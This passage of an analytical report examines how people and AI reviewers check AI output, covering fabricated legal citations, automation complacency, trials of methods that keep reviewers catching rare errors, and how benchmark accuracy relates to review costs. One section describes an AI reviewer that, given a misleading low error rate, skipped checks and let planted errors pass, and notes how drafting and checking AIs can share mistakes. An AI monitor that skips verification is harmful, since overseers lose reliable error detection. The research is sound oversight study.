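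The rate at which ChatGPT models invent legal citations has not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models and looked up the citations. The early models invented around 25% of them, the best model of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. A filer who spends the same time checking as before may therefore miss more errors.

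The lawyers in *Mata* trusted ChatGPT at a time when it invented about a quarter of its citations in comparable tests. Its accuracy can't have earned that trust, so some people skip checks for other reasons, such as ignorance or lack of time. A few later cases look more like over-trust in a better tool. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier" legal research tools, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). Williams cites research in which commercial tools of this kind gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. If those figures still hold, the tools are much less accurate than their reputation suggests.

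### Reviews that existed on paper

In June 2026 a federal court in Mississippi considered a case (*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*) in which a lawyer had filed documents containing invented material, although the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams, discussing the case, argues that such policies require verification without specifying how much checking a given tool and task need. That is a fair criticism, but looking up the citations would presumably have caught this error, so the policy seems to have failed mainly because someone didn't follow it.

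Two cases in Delaware show weaker forms of review. In the first, reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a local lawyer who shared responsibility for a brief with two others said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the second, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place. He responded to a visible sign of the error but missed the error itself, much like the programmers whose extra tests could not have exposed a defect.

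Professional reviewers outside law firms also let such errors through. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that judges' own orders are among the documented cases. The New York Times corrected an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. According to the correction, which Willison reproduces, the remark was an AI-generated summary of his views. Editors presumably read the article before publication, but a plausible quotation gives an editor no reason to question it, and only checking the source would have revealed the error.

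### How an escaped error can come to cost more

The harm formula multiplies the number of escaped errors by the cost of each. In Tempe, inattention mainly made an escape more likely, since an attentive driver who never saw the woman would also have killed her. But a driver who saw her late could still have braked and hit her at a lower speed. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Having somebody ready to take over therefore limits the damage from errors that nobody can fully prevent, though people who have lost skill through disuse will limit it less.

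Errors also do more harm when they are found late. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes before filing, but after filing, the other side and then the judge have to look it up. In *Whiting*, an appeal in which the lawyers cited fake cases and misrepresented the record, the court had to verify every citation. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and made them pay more than $30,000 of their opponents' fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. People who expect errors may keep looking for them after the work has gone out, but those who don't will hear about an error from whoever it hurts.

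Others may build on a wrong result before it is caught. If a judge's order relies on an invented case, later lawyers who check that the order exists will find it and may cite it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a book about AI and truth in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. Anyone who quotes the book may repeat these errors and cite a printed source for them.

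Growing trust can also lead people to hand over work where a mistake does more damage. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. A mistake might now lose the case, rather than waste an hour as it might have in a summary.

The consequences of these errors vary a great deal, and an invented citation does not always change the outcome of a case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of his motion.

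Total cost can rise even when errors become a tenth as common. In an invented example, an error that gets through costs 50 if somebody finds it within a week and 1,000 if it stays hidden for months.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Older AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 8 |
| Found within a week, at 50 each | 18 | 4 |
| Found months later, at 1,000 each | 2 | 4 |
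| Average cost per escaped error | 145 | 525 |
| Total cost | 2,900 | 4,200 |

The better AI makes a tenth as many errors, and fewer than half as many escape. Total cost still rises by 45%, because people now find half of the escaped errors late instead of a tenth of them. In this example, the better AI raises total cost once more than about a third of escaped errors stay hidden for months. In general, total cost rises if the average cost of an escaped error grows by a larger factor than the number of escapes shrinks. The table leaves out time spent checking, so an organisation that saved more than 1,300 by checking less would still have lower costs overall.

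None of the cases shows how large this effect is. Measuring it would require knowing how much harm similar errors did when people still expected them.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports rarely include the uses in which nothing went wrong. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply about 150,000 federal civil cases a year in the United States, excluding prisoners' petitions. If one in ten contained a single document drafted with AI, these cases alone would produce 15,000 such documents a year. Charlotin's count for the first nine or ten months of 2026 is 1,264 cases. Nobody knows how many documents are actually drafted with AI, so the count can't be converted into a miss rate.

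These records also leave out errors that nobody found. Invented cases dominate the record partly because anyone with a legal database can prove that a case doesn't exist. It takes more work to show that a real case doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Williams points out that a missing authority is even harder to catch, since a reviewer would have to redo the research to find it. If better AI invents fewer cases but still leaves out important ones, the number of recorded errors could fall while serious errors continue.

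Most reports don't establish whether a more alert person would have caught the error. The NTSB's calculation for the Tempe crash is unusually good evidence, because the car recorded its position and investigators could measure how far an observer could see. Even there, the board says only that an attentive operator would *likely* have had time to react. It also compares the operator with an attentive driver, but an employer would learn more from a comparison with an ordinary person who has sat through 73 runs. For most workplace errors, nobody reconstructs what happened in this way, and hindsight makes a missed error look easier to spot than it was.

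Defenders of automation can also reply that a system with rare accidents may still be far safer than what it replaced. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance and automated cars with inattentive supervisors would cause 20. Even if investigators blamed complacency for all 20, the automation would have saved 80 lives, which accident reports would not show. Alert supervisors might save another 15, which is a reason to improve supervision but not to go back to manual driving.

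Part of the NTSB's evidence supports this reply. Better automation would probably have saved the woman's life even with the operator watching television. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software also braked in time.

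But the reply depends on the replacement being safe, and the car in Tempe was not. Police had recorded no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road in ten years, or about 60 million northbound trips at the traffic level measured after the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because investigators examined this stretch only after somebody had died there, but the choice of road is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

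Cohen-Sasson finds that courts dismissed 61.1% of the self-represented complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others, with no difference in how often the plaintiffs won. These figures don't show that AI harmed anyone who would have sued without it, because AI may have encouraged people to bring weaker cases. Without it, plaintiffs may have filed a worse complaint or none at all.

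## Trials of ways to keep people catching rare errors

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks reduce missed errors by putting deliberate mistakes into AI output, rotating reviewers between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". These ideas are reasonable, but the article doesn't report a trial of them. Researchers have tested several similar measures, mostly in short experiments and often on work other than checking AI output. A measure that helps people catch more errors may still not be worth using if it takes too long or leads them to reject good work.

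### Planted threats in luggage

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage X-rays for about twenty years. Their system, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. This gives officers more threats to find and regular feedback, and lets managers measure the share of planted threats that officers catch. In the EU, officers who score too low must take extra training.

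*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million planted threat images, which appeared in roughly one bag in 35. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. The odds of catching the real item were almost 50% higher for officers whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher. Scores on planted errors are therefore some guide to performance on real ones. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a 90% score on planted images does not imply a 90% catch rate for real items.

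These results don't show that planting threats makes officers better, because the airport planted them for every officer, so there was no comparison group. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether officers became more skilled or just got to know the images.

Screening officers can also learn to recognize planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. An officer who looks for such flaws will score well on planted images but may miss a real bomb. Basing people's pay on how many planted errors they catch has the same weakness.

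Buser and colleagues also note that an officer who suspects a bag, and then learns that the system planted nothing in it, may conclude that the bag is safe. A programmer who flags a line of code, and then hears that it isn't a planted bug, could make the same mistake.

Measuring one person's catch rate also takes a lot of work. Buser and colleagues wanted at least 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between officers. That took 93 planted images per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when most scores were close to the maximum. If one bag in 35 has a planted image, an officer must screen about 6,500 bags to see 189 of them. A lawyer who reviews 20 AI drafts each working day would need more than a year to review that many drafts.

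### Feedback with more errors in it

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested target rates much higher than one bag in 35. They used a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had to spot blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell. A third of the images had known answers. Participants learned at once whether they had labelled these correctly, and the prizes depended on them. The other two thirds looked the same but gave no feedback, and 20% of them were blasts in every group. Among the feedback images, 20% were blasts for some groups and 50% for others.

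When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the images they were there to label, and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images to be labelled had not changed. This pattern suggests that they became more willing to say "blast" rather than better at recognising one. The method also used a third of all judgements on images that somebody had already labelled. And 20% is not very rare, so the experiment doesn't show how well balanced feedback works when one item in a hundred is wrong.

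Asking several people and taking a majority vote can backfire, as Epping and colleagues show using an earlier experiment with students. When 10% of images were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven people missed even more. If each person independently had a 48.9% chance of catching a given blast, a majority of seven would catch it only 47.6% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, the majority would catch it 97% of the time. Voting therefore reduces misses when most people would catch the error on their own, but increases them when most would miss it.

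Letting either of two reviewers reject an item would do better. On the same assumptions, they would catch about 74% of the errors, but they would also raise more false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because everyone becomes reluctant to report targets when they are rare, and reviewers therefore tend to miss the same ones.

The best result in the field experiment came from correcting people's answers instead of changing their behaviour. Some participants gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to adjust each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers, and adjusted the average in the same way. The first adjustment alone was harmful, and the crowd missed about 55% of blasts. But the crowd's mistakes were systematic. For example, about three quarters of the images it gave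 a probability of 29% to 43% were blasts. After the second adjustment, the crowd missed about 9% of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. A crowd of nine giving plain yes-or-no votes missed 28% of blasts. These figures are for participants whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues ran a fact-checking experiment to study which cases a person should see at all. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an estimate *x* from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so statements with an estimate of 0.8 were true 80% of the time.

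Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate *x* gets the answer right. Somebody who simply follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The organisation should therefore give a case to a person only if

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

People were more accurate than the AI alone only when it put the probability that a statement was true between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI's estimate favored neither answer, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range they would have done better to copy the AI, and they didn't mainly because they relied too much on their own evidence. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the estimate was 0.5.

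The second stage tested policies based on these results with about 2,000 new people. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| The AI | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
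| The AI if confident, otherwise people without it | 74.7% | 16 |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and showing people its estimate on the rest. This policy produced 2.6 more correct answers per hundred statements than letting people decide every case with the estimate, and it took less than half the time. Showing people the estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

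The policy works only if the AI's errors fall mostly where it is unsure. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An AI that puts 99% on every answer and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help people choose which answers to check. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and people have time to check 100 outputs and catch half the errors they see. If eight of the errors are among the 100 least confident outputs, people who check those outputs catch four. If the errors are spread evenly, those 100 outputs contain only one, and people catch half an error on average.

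Errors the AI makes with high confidence still go unreviewed, and the policy treats all errors as equally serious. An organisation with a few decisions where an error would be very serious would therefore have to send those decisions to people, however confident the AI is.

Sorting by confidence helps less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate relies on how people behaved with the older model. If it is right, sorting by confidence is a good way to save checkers' time but does little to keep them useful as AI improves.

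### Manual spells and forced thinking

Another approach is to turn off the automation for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly had to do so. A third group kept the automation throughout.

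All groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, with the automation back on, the first two groups caught significantly more than before. The benefit lasted for at least part of the remaining 40 minutes or so. It's unclear whether the manual period reminded people what a malfunction looks like or just broke the monotony.

Working by hand takes up only ten minutes in ninety, but people may do that work worse than the automation would. In the similar flight simulation from 1993, people watching for malfunctions without automation missed more of them than the better automated routine did. A programmer who writes one function in ten without AI would face the same problem if the AI makes fewer mistakes than she does. The practice might still be worthwhile if it preserves her skill, but a 90-minute experiment is too short to test that.

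Designers can also slow people down. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to click to see it, choose an answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these three kinds of forced reflection. Its middle row is approximate because it is calculated from the other two.

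| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People's accuracy rose 19 points where the AI was wrong and seems to have fallen about 5 points where it was right. With an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, these effects nearly cancel. If they stayed the same with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. The gains and losses would be equal at an error rate of about 21%. These estimates use rounded averages, and the 5-point loss may be partly noise.

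Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the friction, though their average ratings were milder. They rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 with plain explanations) but were only slightly, and not significantly, less willing to use it often. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told the magazine that professionals may put up with friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon tools that demand effort. The friction mainly helped people who already enjoy thinking hard, who are probably not the ones who need help most.

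Friction may work better if it is more specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task together with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. What-if questions, which asked what would happen if a step changed, worked less well, and combining the two kinds brought no further benefit. People nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that relied on a user survey would have chosen the less effective kind.

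### Showing what an agent assumed

An interface could list the agent's assumptions so that people can question them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that looks things up on the web. In the first, people used the agent's ordinary log, a long list of steps and screenshots, and missed small errors that mattered. Ten of twelve attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. The second study compared three kinds of summary. People did worst with a flowchart of the agent's process, and often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They did best with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

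The third study built that list into the log, with links to the evidence, and tested it against the log alone. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the list and 271 without it. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48.

Even that small rise came only from people no longer rejecting right answers, which they had done twice with the old interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6), probably because the list showed a green tick whenever the agent classed a requirement as met, including when it wasn't. A study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement, but an interface that makes people faster and more confident without helping them catch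 more errors could lead them to check less over time.

### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer can skip checks even though it doesn't get bored. Lijo tested this with a Claude model that reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. The reviewer could look up any figure in the company's official filing. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

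In the main test, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewing model the true error rate of 30%, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 wrong figures got through. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made no clear difference, and seven wrong figures still got through. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model labelled the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

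The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. It therefore failed only by not checking enough, and skipping the check was the right choice given what Lijo had told it. The practical lesson is to control what the reviewer is told. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading background restored detection, but a warning did not. Organisations can also require a full check every time, but in a separate comparison, a cheaper model's drafts plus a full review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let any error through.

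Lijo planted the errors in the main test. He had also planned to test how the reviewer handled the drafting model's own errors, but that model made none in 140 briefs. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the drafting and reviewing AIs share a mistake, for example because they learned the same false fact from similar training data or misread an ambiguous request in the same way. In those cases a second opinion is of little use, because the reviewer is likely to accept the wrong answer too.

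Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and an AI checker catches 90% of planted errors. Four of the ten errors come from falsehoods that both systems treat as true, and the checker catches none of those. It catches 90% of the other six, so 4.6 errors escape rather than the one expected from the test with planted errors. If a new version of the first AI removes five of the six errors that the checker could have caught, the error rate halves, but 4.1 errors still escape and the checker's catch rate drops from 54% to 18%.

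How often real systems share errors in this way has to be measured, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone who plans to replace human checkers. People and machines can share errors too, as they did in Anthropic's test of automated review. The surest protection is to give the checker evidence that the writer's mistake can't have affected, which rereading the draft doesn't provide. Lijo's reviewer had the original filings, and a code reviewer can run separately written tests.

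### Which measures caught more errors

| Measure | Errors caught | Length of test | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted threats (Buser and colleagues) | No comparison without planting | Four years | A second look at about 3% of bags |
| Balanced feedback (Epping and colleagues) | More, with more false alarms | Contests of 200 or more images | One image in three already had a label |
| Only uncertain cases (Agarwal and colleagues) | None among confident cases, but higher accuracy overall | 40 statements | 55% less than judging everything |
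| Manual spell (Parasuraman and colleagues) | More | 90 minutes | 10 minutes by hand |
| Forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | 27% instead of 8% | About 15 minutes | Up to 30 seconds per question |
| Listed assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 either way | One hour | 15% less when people found the error |
| AI reviewer told the true error rate (Lijo) | 12 of 12 instead of 3 | Single reviews | 27 minutes per full check, as priced in its instructions |

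Balanced feedback has the best evidence of raising the catch rate on targets that nobody had planted, because Epping and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and measured the effect on ordinary work. However, their targets were cells, not an AI's mistakes. Two other trials used real AI mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping people away from most cases, while the method tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not change the catch rate.

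The evidence on whether the effects last is weaker. Only the airport records cover years, and they can't show whether planting helped. The other trials with people ended within a session or a contest, before anyone could get used to the measure and start to ignore it. A firm with many reviewers could test this fairly cheaply by planting errors in the work given to a randomly chosen half of them for six months, then auditing a sample of everyone's approved output and counting the natural errors each half missed.

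## What a gain in benchmark accuracy is worth

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI gets right. Developers cite it when they announce new versions, and buyers use it to compare models. The value of an additional percentage point of accuracy depends on how people change their checking when the AI improves.

The table applies Lijo's model of checking to systems with three levels of accuracy. As before, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600. Each cell gives the total minutes per task taken up by checking, repairs and escaped errors.

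| Checker | 90% accurate | 99% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 18.3 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Always checks long enough to catch 90% of errors | 18.4 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Believes errors are ten times rarer than they are | 51.8 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves the calibrated checker 12.4 minutes per task, the checker with a fixed routine half as much, and the over-trusting checker 45.8 minutes.

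A checker with a fixed routine spends 11.5 minutes on every task, so each point of accuracy saves her 0.69 minutes in repairs and escaped errors, however good the AI already is. For someone who never checks, each point is worth six minutes. For a calibrated checker who still does some checking, accuracy is worth

0.01 × (*κ*/*q* + *R*)

minutes per percentage point, where *q* is the error rate, *κ* the average time to find an error and *R* the time to repair one. The first term is the checking she can skip and the second is the repairs she no longer makes. The formula gives 0.6 minutes at 90% accuracy, 2.6 at 98% and 6 at 99.15%, where she stops checking. A point near the top of the scale is therefore worth about ten times as much to her as a point at 90%, though both look the same on a leaderboard.

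The over-trusting checker gains most because she starts out much worse off. She could have saved 33.5 of the 45.8 minutes without the upgrade, by checking properly. At 99% she loses only 0.1 minutes to her false belief, since even a correct belief would justify less than a minute of checking. Better accuracy therefore helps careless users most, as long as it doesn't lead them to check less carefully.

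### A more accurate system that costs more

An upgrade can leave a calibrated checker worse off if it leads her to stop checking. Moving from the checked 90% system to an unchecked 96% one raises her total cost by 5.7 minutes per task, from 18.3 to 24. If she instead cut her checking from 12.3 to 7.8 minutes, the recommended level under the model, the same upgrade would lower her total cost by 5.2 minutes, to 13.2.

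With these stakes, the unchecked system has to be more than about 97% accurate to beat the checked one. Its error rate has to be lower than the checked system's average time per task, including time lost to errors, divided by the time lost to each escaped error. The required accuracy rises with the stakes. If an escaped error wastes 100 minutes, an unchecked system needs to be only 91% accurate to beat a well-checked 90% one, but if it wastes 6,000 minutes, the unchecked system has to be 99.5% accurate.

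A buyer who doesn't know what an escaped error costs can calculate a break-even point instead. Lijo proposes reporting the "break-even defect cost", which is the time a change saves divided by the extra escaped errors it causes. Here, dropping the check saves 13.3 minutes of checking and repairs per task and lets through about 3.2 more errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if each extra escaped error causes a loss of less than about seven hours.

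Lijo applies the same measure to the management consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem that researchers had picked because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants who had the AI and an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI therefore saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of work, a trade Lijo doubts many clients would accept.

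### The jump when checking stops

Most people and organisations check AI output by a set routine, and they get the largest benefit from a gain in accuracy when they drop that routine. A perfectly calibrated checker would shorten her checks gradually as accuracy rose, so stopping altogether would save her only a few seconds per check.

The checker who always spends 11.5 minutes gains only 0.6 minutes per task when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. If she then stops checking, she gains another 11 minutes. Stopping makes sense for her once the system is more than about 97.8% accurate, but a higher score doesn't change her routine until somebody decides that the system is good enough.

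Checking also requires some setup, such as opening the sources and remembering what the task was. If this takes five minutes, a calibrated checker should stop checking once the AI reaches 97.3% accuracy, instead of 99.15%. A further point of accuracy is worth about two minutes just below 97.3% and six minutes just above it, because without checking, every error the AI avoids would have gone uncaught.

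The effect on speed is larger still. Lijo reanalyses GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI on professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If every draft were good but the expert still reviewed them all, it would go 3.6 times as fast as without AI, about triple the speed with GPT-5's current drafts. If the expert also stopped reviewing, it would go about 90 times as fast as without AI, a further 25-fold increase.

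It is tempting to declare a system good enough too early, because a developer or manager who stops requiring review gets the full increase in speed immediately, whether or not the system is accurate enough to justify it.

### What a benchmark can certify

In the running example, it takes 352 correct outputs in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that an AI's error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.85%. A perfect score on 300 benchmark tasks would rule out only error rates above 1%, and one mistake would raise that limit to 1.6%.

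Many benchmarks are smaller. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, includes a physics test with 40 questions and a science test with 70 tasks. A system that got all 70 tasks right could still have an error rate of 4.2%, so a perfect score would not show that the unchecked system in the example above was better than the checked system with 90% accuracy.

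The index also has a 1,000-question test, which is big enough in principle to show that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%, provided the AI makes no more than three mistakes. But an AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would make more than three mistakes about three quarters of the time. A test would need about 5,000 tasks for such an AI to pass it nine times in ten.

A few hundred test cases can be too few to confirm even a modest claim about reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that audit hospital records could reach 76% reliability when a person took over some of the cases. One agent, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% on 375 held-out cases while sending only 10.9% of them to a person. It still failed to qualify, because its true reliability could have been as low as 72.5%.

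A benchmark's answer key also has to be right more often than the AI. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) found one wrong answer in his own key, which had marked two models down for correct answers and made a third look perfect because it had made the same mistake. He noticed only because the result seemed implausible. A flawed key can also add greatly to the amount people have to review. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used an AI to extract facts from police reports of car crashes and compared them with the coded crash records. For eight of nine facts, people would have to review nearly every record the AI flagged to reach 90% agreement with the coded records. But the coded records are incomplete, and the paper attributes most of that review to matching them rather than to getting the facts right.

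A small test can still be enough when the stakes are low. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, and about 67 error-free drafts are enough to rule out a rate that high. The drafting model produced 140 error-free drafts, so at those stakes its user could have skipped the review. However, the drafts covered only 20 sets of companies, which makes them weaker evidence than 140 unrelated ones. The test also used the actual work. A general benchmark rarely contains the buyer's own tasks, so even a very large one may not show whether the buyer can skip the review.

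### Equal scores and unequal amounts of review

Researchers questioned whether accuracy measures usefulness well before today's chatbots. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued that people learn where an AI fails, and that an update can improve its accuracy while moving its errors to places people no longer check. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

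For example, an AI processes 1,000 invoices and makes 100 errors, all on invoices in foreign currencies. Its user checks only the foreign-currency invoices, catching 90 of the errors and missing 10. A new version makes only 50 errors, but they are all on domestic invoices, so she misses all 50. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but five times as many errors get through. The compatibility score of 94% gives some warning, because the new version fails on 50 of the 900 invoices that the old one got right.

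Bansal and colleagues showed that such updates could make people and AI perform worse together, and that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three datasets. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), they modelled a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone. The most accurate AI did not always give the best joint result, because a slightly less accurate one could be more predictable. The work assumed a rational user instead of studying real people, so it shows only what such a user could gain.

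Updates still change the kind of error an AI makes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, but 14 points lower on one test in the firm's separate coding index because it left out key facts more often. Sibley and colleagues' experiment with near-perfect automation suggests that omissions are among the hardest errors to catch.

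Chatrath and colleagues tested whether AI agents with similar accuracy need similar amounts of human review. Each agent read a patient's record and answered a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated its confidence, and a person reviewed the cases that fell below a set level. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

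The difference came from how well each agent's confidence matched its results. In the half of cases where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time.

Results at a single target are noisy, though, because an agent's confidence takes only a limited number of values and the threshold must fall between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values, and the only way to meet the target was to have people review every case. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

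They also assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4's arrangement qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 80.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 5's. Their figures imply that the agent was wrong in roughly half of the cases that Sonnet 5 passed to people, but in only about a third of those from GPT-5.4. If people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, reviewers should do better with Sonnet 5, which would add to its advantage.

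In Ahuja's study, the most accurate tools needed the most review. He ran four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial firms and calculated how much of the output a person must check to leave errors in at most 1% of it.

| Tool | Output correct | Output to inspect | Stayed within 1% on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
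| Also rereads and corrects its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Citing sources and stating confidence halved the amount of inspection needed, although accuracy fell by 1.4 points. But the 100% figure is based on the assumption that a reviewer who isn't told the tool's confidence has to read everything. A real reviewer would have other clues. Every tool extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but they were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling accounts, so she could skip the extracted fields and concentrate on the reconciliations. The calculation also counts every error a person inspects as caught, which is hard to believe given the experiments on rare errors.

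### Consistency and guessing

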